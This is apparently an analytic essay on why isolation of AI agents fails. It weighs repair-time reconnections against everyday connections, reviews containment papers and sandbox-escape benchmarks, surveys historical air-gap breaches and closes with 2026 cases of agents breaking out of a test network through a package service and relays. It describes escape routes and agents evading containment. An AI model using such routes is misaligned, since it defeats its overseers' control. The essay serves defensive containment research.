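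To settle such a case, an investigator would need a record of when someone opened the link, for what job, when they meant to close it, and whether anybody later reviewed it and decided to keep it. If staff opened the link for a repair and forgot it, a later breach still counts toward the reconnection view. If a responsible person knew about the link and adopted it as a permanent service before the breach, the case counts toward the everyday view, whatever the link's origin, because that person could have closed it instead. Without a record, the investigator should classify the case as "origin unknown".

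In its guidance, NCSC asks operators to write a business case for each connection, covering its purpose, its risks and the senior person accountable for it, but the minimum contents don't include a closing date. NCSC also recommends disabling connections when nobody needs them. However, it raises the question of whether an exposure was meant to be temporary or permanent, and how long it has lasted, in its advice on investigating equipment already found exposed to the internet, when the engineer who knew the answer may have left.

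By this standard, McGurk's connections don't support either view, because the figures don't include how any of them began. The origin of the Davis-Besse connection is also unknown, though the consultant's continuing use of the line makes a standing arrangement more likely. After the worm, FirstEnergy began to require documentation of every external connection to its internal network. Such a list would have included the consultant's line, but it would also have needed to give the reason for the line and a closing date to show which view the case supports.

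## The view that isolation cannot hold a capable and useful system

People who blame temporary reconnections and people who blame everyday connections both expect that the laboratory's agent would stay inside if the laboratory documented every link and supervised every repair. A third group doubts this. They argue that a strong enough system will find a flaw in the barrier or persuade somebody to let it out, and that its owners will choose to open the barrier anyway because a system nobody may use is worth little. If either argument is right, it matters much less whether somebody opened a link for a repair that night.

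### From leakproofing to containment

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem of "leakproofing" the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to define this problem formally and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from the AI while people benefit from it. Yampolskiy (2022) makes the stronger claim that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Neither claim does much to settle whether isolation can work in a laboratory, because a delay may be enough for a week-long test, and a system that nobody can fully control might still fail to get through a particular barrier.

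Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, support the capability argument with the security records of the main products for sandboxing and for running virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones). Every product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years, and new flaws were still turning up at a rate that suggested many more. People can probably fix the flaws that are easy for them to find, but Babcock and colleagues see no reason to think that any of these products could withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They infer this from how often people find flaws, and the inference assumes that a cleverer searcher would always have something left to find.

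They don't think an air gap solves the problem either. Disconnecting the laboratory from the internet doesn't stop an AI from tampering with its own test results, interfering with the monitoring or making lasting changes to the hardware. They still want containment as a way to test AI systems while researchers work on making the systems themselves safe, though they accept that it can't be the long-term answer. An earlier paper by the same three, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), also starts from the need to test such systems before anyone uses them. They advise combining several different kinds of barrier with intrusion detection, so that one flaw doesn't release the system.

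On persuasion, they mention AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal "AI box" experiment, in which a person playing an AI tries to talk another person into releasing it. They take it as a reason to think the human side of containment is difficult. Even so, they are more hopeful about preventing persuasion than about preventing hacking. They credit Yampolskiy's paper, and a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on an AI that only answers questions, with ways of limiting communication so that even a superintelligent AI could not trick its operator. They also point out that few people need to deal with a contained AI, so a laboratory can screen and train them all. This is reassuring only if nobody else gets involved, and in the Friday-night repair, the supplier's technician was someone nobody at the laboratory had met.

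Babcock and colleagues don't treat maintenance as a separate danger, though some of their remarks come close. They worry that a researcher who runs into a container's limits will break something "security-critical" to get around them, and that developers will ignore or disable an alarm that seems to give false warnings. They also expect the high stakes to cause stress and mistakes. All of this could happen on an ordinary working day, but it also fits the engineer's evening.

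### A proof about all programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021), appears to make a stronger argument. It offers a mathematical proof that containment is impossible, so its definition of containment matters.

They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes in the state of the world, *D*, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that finishes and gives the right answer for every program and input.

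The proof that no such test exists relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* eventually stops when it runs on *I*. Now take any *T* and *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops:

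Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

Applying a perfect harm test to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that *R* can simulate any program, and that its possible inputs include everything such a program could receive.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single test works for all programs. The laboratory has just one agent, so the proof doesn't show that its sandbox will fail. Many individual cases of an undecidable problem are easy. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the most that a simple machine of a given size can write before it stops. No general method solves it, yet they note that mathematicians had exact answers for machines with fewer than five working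 states.

More importantly, most barriers don't depend on prediction. A missing cable stops harmful and harmless messages alike, so the laboratory doesn't need to tell them apart. A control that blocks everything would never let harm through, and it fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless actions. The proof rules out a perfect filter, one that stops all the harm and none of the useful work, so it supports the argument from demand better than the argument from capability. The proof even depends on isolation at one step, since HaltHarm is harmless while it runs *T* only if *T* can't affect the outside world.

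Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. People run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. Engineers can also prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that either kind of reassurance applies to a superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about future machines and doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof also doesn't involve time, so we can't use it to judge whether a system is more dangerous during a repair than during normal operation.

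### Escaping from flawed sandboxes

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether models could escape from containers, a common and lightweight kind of sandbox that shares the core of its host machine's operating system. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. For each, the researchers planted a known weakness, told the model it was in a container, and asked it to fetch a line of text from the host. The host was itself a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that escaped the container was still enclosed.

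Nine models made five attempts at each task, apart from a few interrupted runs. A security expert had rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The ratings correspond fairly closely to the type of weakness, so the results are relevant to the dispute about openings and barrier flaws.

| Difficulty | Planted weaknesses | Success of the best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
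|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Six tasks, all mistakes in settings or permissions | High, and nearly every attempt for Opus 4.5 |
| 3 | Seven tasks: five known software flaws and two excessive permissions | 40% each |
| 4–5 | Five tasks, all known software flaws | None |

The figure for Opus 4.5 on the easiest tasks is calculated from its other results. It succeeded on 49% of all attempts, including 40% of those on seven tasks and none on five, so it must have escaped almost every time on the other six. This calculation is approximate because an update to the paper gives the overall rate as 56%, which doesn't fit the other numbers. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of attempts. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an agent or an attacker could afford plenty of them.

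The gap between easy and hard tasks soon narrowed. The update covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved every task at least once, but its budget was 40 times as large as the earlier models', so part of the improvement may come from the longer runs. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the agent because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. Someone who blames containment failures on temporary reconnections might object that an agent that breaks its sandbox without getting out has still given the staff a reason to come and repair the sandbox. The benchmark ends at the crash, so it doesn't test what a tired engineer would do next.

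It also leaves out much of the capability argument. The researchers planted only known weaknesses, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can get through a barrier without known flaws. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the test didn't include attempts to persuade staff. During development, models found four routes out that the researchers hadn't intended, two of them through default login details on the outer machine. The researchers fixed these, but the routes give some support to the view that everyday errors matter, since even people building a test of isolation had left ways out.

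### A network without a planted way in

A barrier without a planted flaw would be a better test, and AISI came closer to that in December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls, in which the two OpenAI models had to find their own way. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the new one to hold for much longer.

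The conditions favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. Automated protection was running on the machines, but there was no security team to respond to the intrusion. One of Windows's standard protections was off for technical reasons. AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. It isn't clear how much harder the test would have been without this mistake. The test was meant to show what models can do against a well-built defence, but the router was, in the terms used for the laboratory, an unnoticed opening.

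Irregular, the firm whose test environment had exposed Anthropic's models to the internet, also tested GPT-6 Astra, with a less dramatic result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but reports no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls its network hardened, so the two evaluators probably mean slightly different things by the word. The difference matters because OpenAI uses the word to define its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which a model can meet by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when people give it only a goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

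To attack a network or escape a sandbox, an agent looks for a weakness in a service it is allowed to contact and uses it to gain access it isn't supposed to have. OpenAI's agents did this to the package service in July. But the Zero Energy models started with a connection to a network that had three separate sections and many services to examine. The laboratory's sandbox might offer only a package proxy and the channel to the control program, which leaves less to attack. An agent behind a real air gap has no network service to reach.

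The laboratory also controls the computer that its agent runs on, and can pause the agent if somebody notices a problem. AISI's test had nobody watching for the attack, and 15 hours is a long time for an attack to go unnoticed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders, since tests against passive systems may soon be too easy to be informative. The December result is decent evidence that an unmonitored sandbox with many services won't contain the best current models, but it is little evidence about an air gap or a sandbox with a single well-guarded channel.

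### What a useful system costs in isolation

The argument from demand applies to any agent people want something from, clever or not. Babcock and colleagues divide containment into light, medium and heavy. Light containment includes firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, which are inexpensive and cause little inconvenience. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence. One of their examples is limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled so that the AI can't use them to send a message.

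This would be hopeless for the laboratory's agent. A repaired program of only 10 kilobytes contains 80,000 binary digits, so even without the shuffling, the agent would have to answer up to 80,000 yes-or-no questions to deliver it. The laboratory could not have both strong isolation and a repaired program. Babcock and colleagues think that in a race, even responsible researchers would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind, and would accept only measures that leave costs roughly unchanged.

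People who use agents now seem to face the same choice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of such agents. One of those papers examined 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent systems and found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Busy users probably choose unrestricted access. AISI's testers also chose openness in the test that went wrong in July.

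This makes it likely that owners will connect a useful system to something, but it doesn't show that isolation fails. If the laboratory tests its agent for a month in a closed sandbox and then sells it to customers, the sandbox has worked, and any later harm comes from the decision to sell. Isolation fails only if the agent crosses a boundary that the laboratory still meant to keep.

Demand can also cause the emergency reconnections that it is supposed to make unimportant. A manager who wants the agent's repair on the live servers tonight is choosing to open the boundary because the system is useful, and is also making an emergency reconnection. The two arguments differ only over what happens next. If the laboratory closes the link in the morning, the case supports the concern about temporary openings, but if it keeps the link because it is so convenient, demand is the better explanation.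 Rashidi describes a related problem at a smaller scale, in which permission that an agent receives for one part of a task remains valid after that part is finished. That permission remains a risk even if nobody wants it any more.

### When intact barriers also start to fall

The SandboxEscapeBench results are one reply to the capability argument. The best models of late 2025 almost always escaped when there was a mistake in the settings, but never when they had to exploit the hardest software flaws. If that gap is typical, the times when people change settings, including during repairs, still matter a great deal because that is when mistakes are introduced.

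The gap may not last, though. In the earlier example of the laboratory's four controls, one attempt in ten succeeded during the repair hour, and that hour accounted for about 58% of the month's expected escapes. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds once in 100 tries against the intact controls and once in two during the repair. The repair hour is now five times as dangerous, but it accounts for only about 6% of expected escapes because the risk in the other 729 hours has grown by a much larger factor. Timing matters less as agents get better only if they improve faster against intact barriers than against weakened ones. Mythos Preview's results suggest that they do when the barriers have known flaws. There is little evidence for barriers without known flaws, since Zero Energy had a setup error of its own.

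Repairs could also matter more as agents get stronger. RAND observed one model saving time and money by building on a different model's break-in. A later model did much the same in OpenAI's package service in July. After an incomplete clean-up, a laboratory may therefore face a stronger agent than the one that first broke in.

Even where the reply works, it supports a broader claim than the one about reconnections, because people also change settings when they build a test, add a team or move to new machines. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access had nothing to do with a repair, and there is no sign that AISI's router error did either. To find out how much repairs add, someone would have to compare how often changes made under pressure and changes made at leisure leave mistakes behind. Researchers have made little progress even on the simpler question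 of how often people write the rules wrongly. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest author for its rules, and that none of the work deals with mistakes in writing them.

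## When breaches of isolated networks happened

Nobody has directly compared hurried changes with unhurried ones, but investigators have published many accounts of breaches into and out of isolated networks. An account is useful as evidence about reconnections only if it describes what was happening at the time as well as the route, and many describe only the route.

### Seventeen frameworks and the USB drive

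The largest collection of cases comes from the antivirus company ESET (2021), which compared all the malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework here is a group of malicious programs that work together. ESET counted 17, including three it knew only from leaked documents. All 17 were for spying and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap.

ESET also looked for covert physical signals in the 17 and found no actual or suspected use of them. Malware that uses such signals leaks data from a disconnected computer through a physical side effect of the computer's operation. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University has shown that many of these techniques work, and some have allegedly been seen in real attacks.

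This helps anyone defending an air gap, because they can concentrate on portable drives, but it does little to settle the dispute about timing. In the laboratory, a USB drive could hold the agent's weekly test data or the technician's midnight firmware, and malware on it would look the same to an investigator either way.

With most of the frameworks, the timing of the breach depends on the victim's own staff. The attackers first infect a computer that has an internet connection, often with an email attachment. Their program waits until somebody plugs in a USB drive, then copies malicious code onto it. Somebody carries the drive to the isolated network, where the code runs, either automatically through a flaw in Windows or because a user opens a decoy document. The malware collects files and hides them on the drive. When somebody plugs the drive back into the connected computer, the program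 there sends the files to the attackers.

The attackers don't choose when their malware crosses into the isolated network. If staff carry a drive across every week and a technician brings one twice a year, routine transfers make up 52 of the year's 54 crossings, and malware that crosses on the first available drive will probably arrive on a routine one. A technician's drive may be more likely to carry malware, though, because it has been in other companies' computers.

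Spying also requires a drive to carry data back out of the isolated network. This applied to all the frameworks, though about half could only send data out and the rest could also receive commands. A single repair visit might bring malware in and never give it a chance to send anything back. Spying that lasts for years therefore probably depends on drives crossing regularly, which fits the view that breaches happen during everyday work, while sabotage can succeed with one crossing.

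In a few cases no internet-connected computer is involved, and ESET thinks someone brings a specially prepared drive to the site. The breach is deliberate, but it could happen during a repair job or an ordinary day's work, depending on why the person was in the building.

### Agent.BTZ and the drives in constant use

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a worm called Agent.BTZ trying to send messages out of a classified military network. It had also reached the network for top-secret material. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that the analysts could not tell how long it had been there. It had appeared on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008.

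The accounts of the first infection differ slightly. According to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that it began when someone put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to CHDS, a US centre for homeland-security studies, Lynn said in a speech that someone used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Nakashima gives a likely scenario in which someone in Afghanistan first used the drive at an internet cafe. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

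Even so, the breach fairly clearly happened during normal operation, since none of these accounts involves a repair or an incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* describes flash drives as in constant use in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Nakashima mentions officers who relied on them for combat imagery and after-action reports. Under the rule for disks that staff carry regularly, the drives were a standing connection. Treating a war zone as one long emergency would make every transfer there an emergency reconnection, and the label would stop being useful.

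The breach may also have been an accident. Lynn maintained that the worm had ties to a foreign intelligence service, but some of the people who cleaned it up told Shachtman they couldn't see the evidence. Agent.BTZ was a variant of a common worm that the security firm Symantec had given its lowest risk rating. The classified networks had very limited connections to the internet, so the worm had little chance of sending anything back. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that it ever did. If the doubters are right, a fairly ordinary worm got into the military's secret networks because people were carrying so many drives back and forth.

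The Pentagon closed the connection by banning the drives in November 2008, which annoyed officers in the field. It kept the ban until February 2010. The clean-up took nearly 14 months.

### Stuxnet and GoldenJackal

Stuxnet is probably the most famous breach of an isolated network, but it is little help in determining when such breaches happen. The Los Angeles Times' *Virtual war a real threat* (2011) reports that experts think the worm damaged many of Iran's uranium centrifuges by making them spin at irregular speeds. ESET describes the Windows flaw it exploited, which let code run from a USB drive without any action by the user. We can't infer from these accounts whether the drive came in with a contractor on a repair job or with an employee on a routine errand, so we classify the occasion as unknown.

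GoldenJackal, an espionage group, has breached air-gapped government networks at least twice. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes one set of tools the group used against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The group used another set against a government organisation in an EU country on various occasions between May 2022 and March 2024. Colostate: Tech & News' *European Govt Air-Gapped Systems Breached Using Custom Malware* dates the embassy attacks to September 2019 and July 2021.

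GoldenJackal used USB drives, but The Register's *Moscow-adjacent GoldenJackal gang strikes air-gapped systems with custom malware* (2024) says it is unclear how the group's tools reached their targets. The European operation lasted almost two years, so the tools seem more likely to have arrived through regular use of USB drives than during a single repair visit. This is only a guess based on how such tools usually work, so the route remains unknown.

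### Two power plants in one bulletin

The case that best matches the claim about reconnections happened at an American power company. ICS-CERT's *ICS CERT Monitor*, a bulletin from the US government team that responded to security incidents in industrial control systems, describes a virus in the company's turbine controls in early October 2012. During a scheduled outage for equipment upgrades, an outside technician had loaded software updates from a USB drive without knowing that it carried a virus. The virus affected about ten computers and delayed the plant's restart by about three weeks. ICS-CERT published the case on 28 December, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Last Monitor for 2012* (2012).

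The breach clearly happened during a temporary reconnection, since the technician brought the drive in for one job. It wasn't an emergency reconnection, because the company had scheduled the outage, and there is no sign that anyone hurried or overrode an approval. The case resembles the planned version of the laboratory's repair, where unfamiliar equipment can still bring something in. ICS-CERT doesn't describe how isolated the turbine network was, so the case is good evidence about maintenance but weaker evidence about air gaps.

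The same bulletin describes a case that supports the everyday view. At another power plant, an employee routinely used a USB drive to back up the settings of the control systems. When the drive began to malfunction, the employee asked the IT staff to check it. Their antivirus software found three pieces of malware, one of which was linked to malware that ICS-CERT calls sophisticated. ICS-CERT then found signs of the sophisticated malware on two engineering workstations critical to running the plant, but not on the plant's eleven operator stations.

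By the same rule, a drive in routine use is a standing connection, and this breach happened during normal operation. ICS-CERT doesn't trace the infection further back, so the drive may have picked up the malware from a workstation instead of delivering it.

The two plants are about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the published record, since they share the same medium, industry and investigators. They also show why a count of known cases might mislead. The turbine virus disabled computers while the company was trying to restart the plant, so people were bound to notice. The malware at the other plant was found only because a USB drive happened to be faulty. If these cases are typical, infections during maintenance are more likely to be recorded than infections during ordinary work.

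The turbine virus did more measurable harm, but the other infection could have become more serious. Neither engineering workstation had a backup, so a failed clean-up could have damaged the plant's operations, and ICS-CERT had to work out a safe procedure with the control system's vendor.

### A new machine at TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had a much more expensive infection. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to affect its computers and chipmaking tools. TSMC (2018) explained two days later that staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and that the virus spread once the tool was on the company's network. By then TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools. In its 2018 annual report, TSMC added that the new equipment had already contained the malware and that the company's firewalls had failed to stop it from spreading. The incident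 cost NT$2,596 million, or about US$85 million.

Strictly speaking, the virus came in on the first day of a standing connection, because TSMC was connecting the tool so that it could make chips for years. A temporary reconnection is one that staff mean to close. People who blame temporary reconnections would probably still cite this case, since it happened during a deployment and involved an outside supplier's equipment.

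Nothing in either of the company's accounts suggests that the installation was urgent, so the case is better evidence for the broader idea that changes are dangerous, whether or not they are meant to be temporary. TSMC seems to have drawn that lesson, since it introduced an automated system to prevent staff from installing unprotected tools, which would work equally well whether or not staff were busy. The factory network also wasn't isolated in the way an embassy's air-gapped network is, so the case is more useful as evidence about barriers between machines than about barriers to the outside world.

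### Microsoft's missing key

For about six months, a breach at Microsoft seemed to be an almost perfect example of a repair that defeated isolation. In the spring of 2023, hackers in China whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and into 503 related personal accounts. They got in by forging login tokens with one of Microsoft's signing keys. The State Department noticed something odd on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June but still had to explain how the hackers had got it.

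In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* explained how the hackers probably got the key. In April 2021, a signing system crashed inside Microsoft's isolated production network and left a crash dump, a snapshot of what the system was doing. The dump should not have contained the key, but a software error let it in and nobody noticed. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but it called this the most probable explanation.

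On this explanation, people took a crash dump out of an isolated system to study a fault, and the dump included the key. But in March 2024 Microsoft corrected the post to say it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the system, and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account.

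The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its September post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it for another four months. The technology news site TechTarget quotes the Board's complaint that Microsoft corrected the post only after the Board's "repeated questioning".

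The occasion and the route are therefore unknown. Even if the first account is right, the case would be difficult to classify. Microsoft first said that moving crash dumps out was consistent with its standard debugging process, then clarified that it had only meant that nothing prohibited this at the time. If engineers exported a dump after most crashes, the exports were more like a standing connection, but if they made an exception for one difficult fault, it was a temporary reconnection. Neither version includes any sign of haste.

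There is firmer evidence that a different fault contributed to the breach. The Board found that Microsoft had replaced this type of key by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when it stopped after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic warning for keys that were getting too old. Microsoft had issued the stolen key in 2016 and originally intended to retire it in March 2021. Because Microsoft stopped replacing keys after the outage, the old key still worked two years later, much like the supplier's account that the laboratory's engineer forgot to delete. Stopping key replacement didn't open a connection, though, so the case supports the argument that incidents leave weaknesses behind but doesn't count as a breach during a reconnection.

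An ordinary programming mistake mattered at least as much. The key was for consumer accounts and should not have worked for government or company email. Microsoft's mail developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked for this, so the mail system accepted the key.

### What industrial surveys count

Surveys of people who look after industrial systems can help show how common each cause is, which a handful of cases can't. Parsons (2025), in *2025 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Budget*, surveyed more than 180 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with sponsorship from the security company OPSWAT. About 27% said their organisation had experienced at least one control system incident in the past year. Parsons then asked how the attackers had first got in, and respondents could choose several answers.

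| First way in | Respondents | What it suggests about the occasion |
|---|---|---|
| A compromise of the office IT network | 58% | Usually a standing connection between the two networks |
| A device that the internet can reach | 33% | Unclear, since the exposure could be permanent or left over from a repair |
| An engineering workstation | 30% | Unclear |
| A flaw in a public-facing application | 27% | Usually normal running |
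| Transient devices, including vendor laptops | 27% | Often maintenance |

Maintenance devices are a substantial minority in these figures, but the office network is well ahead, which favours the everyday view. The sample is tiny, though. The percentages for this question all fit a group of 33 people, of whom 19 would have chosen the office network and nine transient devices. Even if those 33 were a random sample, which they almost certainly weren't, the true figure for transient devices could be from about 15% to 44%.

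Parsons also writes that 27% of attacks came from transient devices. That doesn't follow, because the 27% is a share of respondents, who could tick more than one cause and some of whom had several incidents.

The larger SANS survey that year does not show how many incidents came through temporary links opened for remote support, the other main reason for opening such links. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) had 330 respondents, 22% of whom reported an incident in the past year. Half of those incidents involved unauthorised external access, which Christopher treats as a warning about remote connections. However, the category on the questionnaire was unauthorised access by an "external actor", which describes who got in but not how. It would cover a hijacked vendor session during a repair, a stolen password for a permanent link, and much else.

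Some respondents might not have been able to answer a more precise question. Almost a third had no formal central inventory of their remote access points, or none at all. At most 13% had fully introduced session recording or live approval of remote sessions. Without records like these, organizations can't easily tell afterwards why a link was open.

An older survey, from 2022, gives removable media a larger role. Security Magazine reports that 41% of respondents named compromises of the IT network as a way in, and 37% named removable media. These figures do not support blaming reconnections, because the removable media category does not separate drives by why they were brought in. It would include both USB drives from the two power plants, one brought in for an upgrade and the other for routine backups.

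Newer descriptions of incidents also leave out what was happening on the day the intruders arrived. In a review of attacks on industrial systems in 2025, the SANS Institute notes that many of the most disruptive ones hit supporting systems, such as those that manage identities, and never touched the industrial controllers. It also observes that organisations may detect an intruder but leave the access in place, because removing it requires coordination with plant operators. This suggests that never interrupting operations creates a problem in normal running, but it describes only how intruders stay in.

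### Which breaches become known

All of these cases are breaches that somebody noticed and chose to publish. ESET found that several espionage frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. GoldenJackal was inside the network of the embassy in Belarus by 2019, more than two years before ESET published its count of 17 frameworks, and that count almost certainly doesn't include it. Companies like ESET rely on reports that their software sends back from customers' computers, and an air-gapped computer doesn't send any.

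Late discovery can make it impossible to establish the circumstances of a breach. If an investigator finds malware five years after it arrived, the visitor log may be gone, and nobody will remember whether a technician brought in the drive. Microsoft couldn't reconstruct a transfer from two years earlier on its own network, partly because it hadn't kept the logs. Some of the breaches whose circumstances are unknown therefore probably happened during reconnections.

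There is also a bias in the other direction. A scheduled outage has a date, a purpose and a named contractor, which a report can easily include if something goes wrong. An employee who carries a drive across the gap every week leaves much less to record. Reports that state the occasion may therefore do so because it was unusual. The infections at the power plant and at TSMC were also hard to keep quiet, because computers stopped working. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

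ESET's definition of air-gapped malware also limits its study. The definition covers only frameworks with a covert, offline way to communicate between the isolated system and the attacker. A common virus that gets in on a technician's drive and causes damage wouldn't qualify, so ESET would have left out the turbine infection even if it knew about it. The study can be used to learn how spies cross air gaps, but it would miss most accidents during maintenance.

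Early reports can also be wrong about whether there was a breach. In its 2012 bulletin, ICS-CERT recalled a report that a water utility in Illinois had been hacked from Russia. ICS-CERT's investigators and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, and thought a pump had probably failed from wear caused by minerals in the water. This case and Microsoft's crash dump are good reasons to wait for a second account of an incident before basing a theory on it.

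In the table below, one of the eight breaches clearly happened during a temporary reconnection, which was planned. Three happened during normal operation, if we include TSMC's installation and accept the most likely account of Agent.BTZ. We don't know whether the other four happened during reconnections, so the total that did could be anything from one to five. Adding Davis-Besse, where a worm came in through a consultant's line of unknown origin, wouldn't change this much. None of the eight is a documented emergency reconnection, so these cases don't yet support the narrower claim about emergencies. Emergencies may rarely cause breaches of isolated networks, or organisations may not publish the ones that do.

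| Case | What crossed the boundary | Route | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.BTZ, US military, found in 2008 | A worm on a USB drive | Standing connection, since troops used drives constantly | Probably normal running |
| Stuxnet, Iran | A worm on a USB drive | Unknown, because the drive's purpose is unknown | Unknown |
| GoldenJackal, embassy in Belarus, 2019 and 2021 | Spying tools and stolen data, with the help of USB drives | Unknown | Unknown |
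| GoldenJackal, European government body, 2022 to 2024 | Spying tools and stolen data, with the help of USB drives | Unknown | Unknown |
| US power plant, workstations, reported in 2012 | Malware on an employee's backup drive | Standing connection | Normal running |
| US power company, turbine controls, 2012 | A virus on a technician's USB drive | Deliberate opening | Temporary reconnection, planned |
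| TSMC, 2018 | A virus inside new equipment | Standing connection, on its first day | Normal running, during an installation |
| Microsoft signing key, used in 2023 | A secret key, going out | Unknown | Unknown, after Microsoft corrected its first account |

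## When AI agents reached outside systems in 2026

Developers keep transcripts of AI agents' test runs, so accounts of the 2026 incidents often include the day an agent got out, and sometimes the minute. By contrast, someone who carries an infected drive across an air gap rarely leaves a record of when or why.

Readers can also use these accounts to tell whether the boundary was closed or open at that moment. It was closed if the agent had no permitted way onto the internet and needed a flaw to get there. Otherwise it was open, either by mistake or by design. A boundary can also be newly restored, if staff had just returned it to service after an outage. This last state is the most relevant to people who blame temporary reconnections.

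### Forty days through the package service

According to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file of their own on 20 April to the company's package service, which they were only supposed to fetch software from. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and over the next few days other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, at 18:24 UTC, agents used a flaw in the service to make it contact the internet on their behalf.

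The boundary was closed at that point, but other agents got out the same evening through OpenAI's web cache, a route that was open by design. At 20:04 they used the cache to write to Hugging Face with a login token its owner had left exposed online. By 20:54 they had built a relay there and were running a web search through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack on Hugging Face.

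In its first public statement on that attack, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated", with package installation as the only permitted use of the network. That is a fair description of the design, but agents had been able to get internet access through package installation since May.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

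On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' own traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July.

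The alarm worked, but the people who investigated it left the route open. Nobody was repairing anything, and there is no sign that anyone was in a hurry, so this decision is hard to blame on reconnections.

The outage came about 40 days after 26 May. OpenAI's table mostly records the first time agents did each thing, so we can't tell whether they reached the internet every day. It also lists a further advance on 4 June, when agents sent a request through the package service to a public relay site. Agents had therefore found a way out by the start of the 40 days, but they may have used it only occasionally.

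### A rebuild on a holiday weekend

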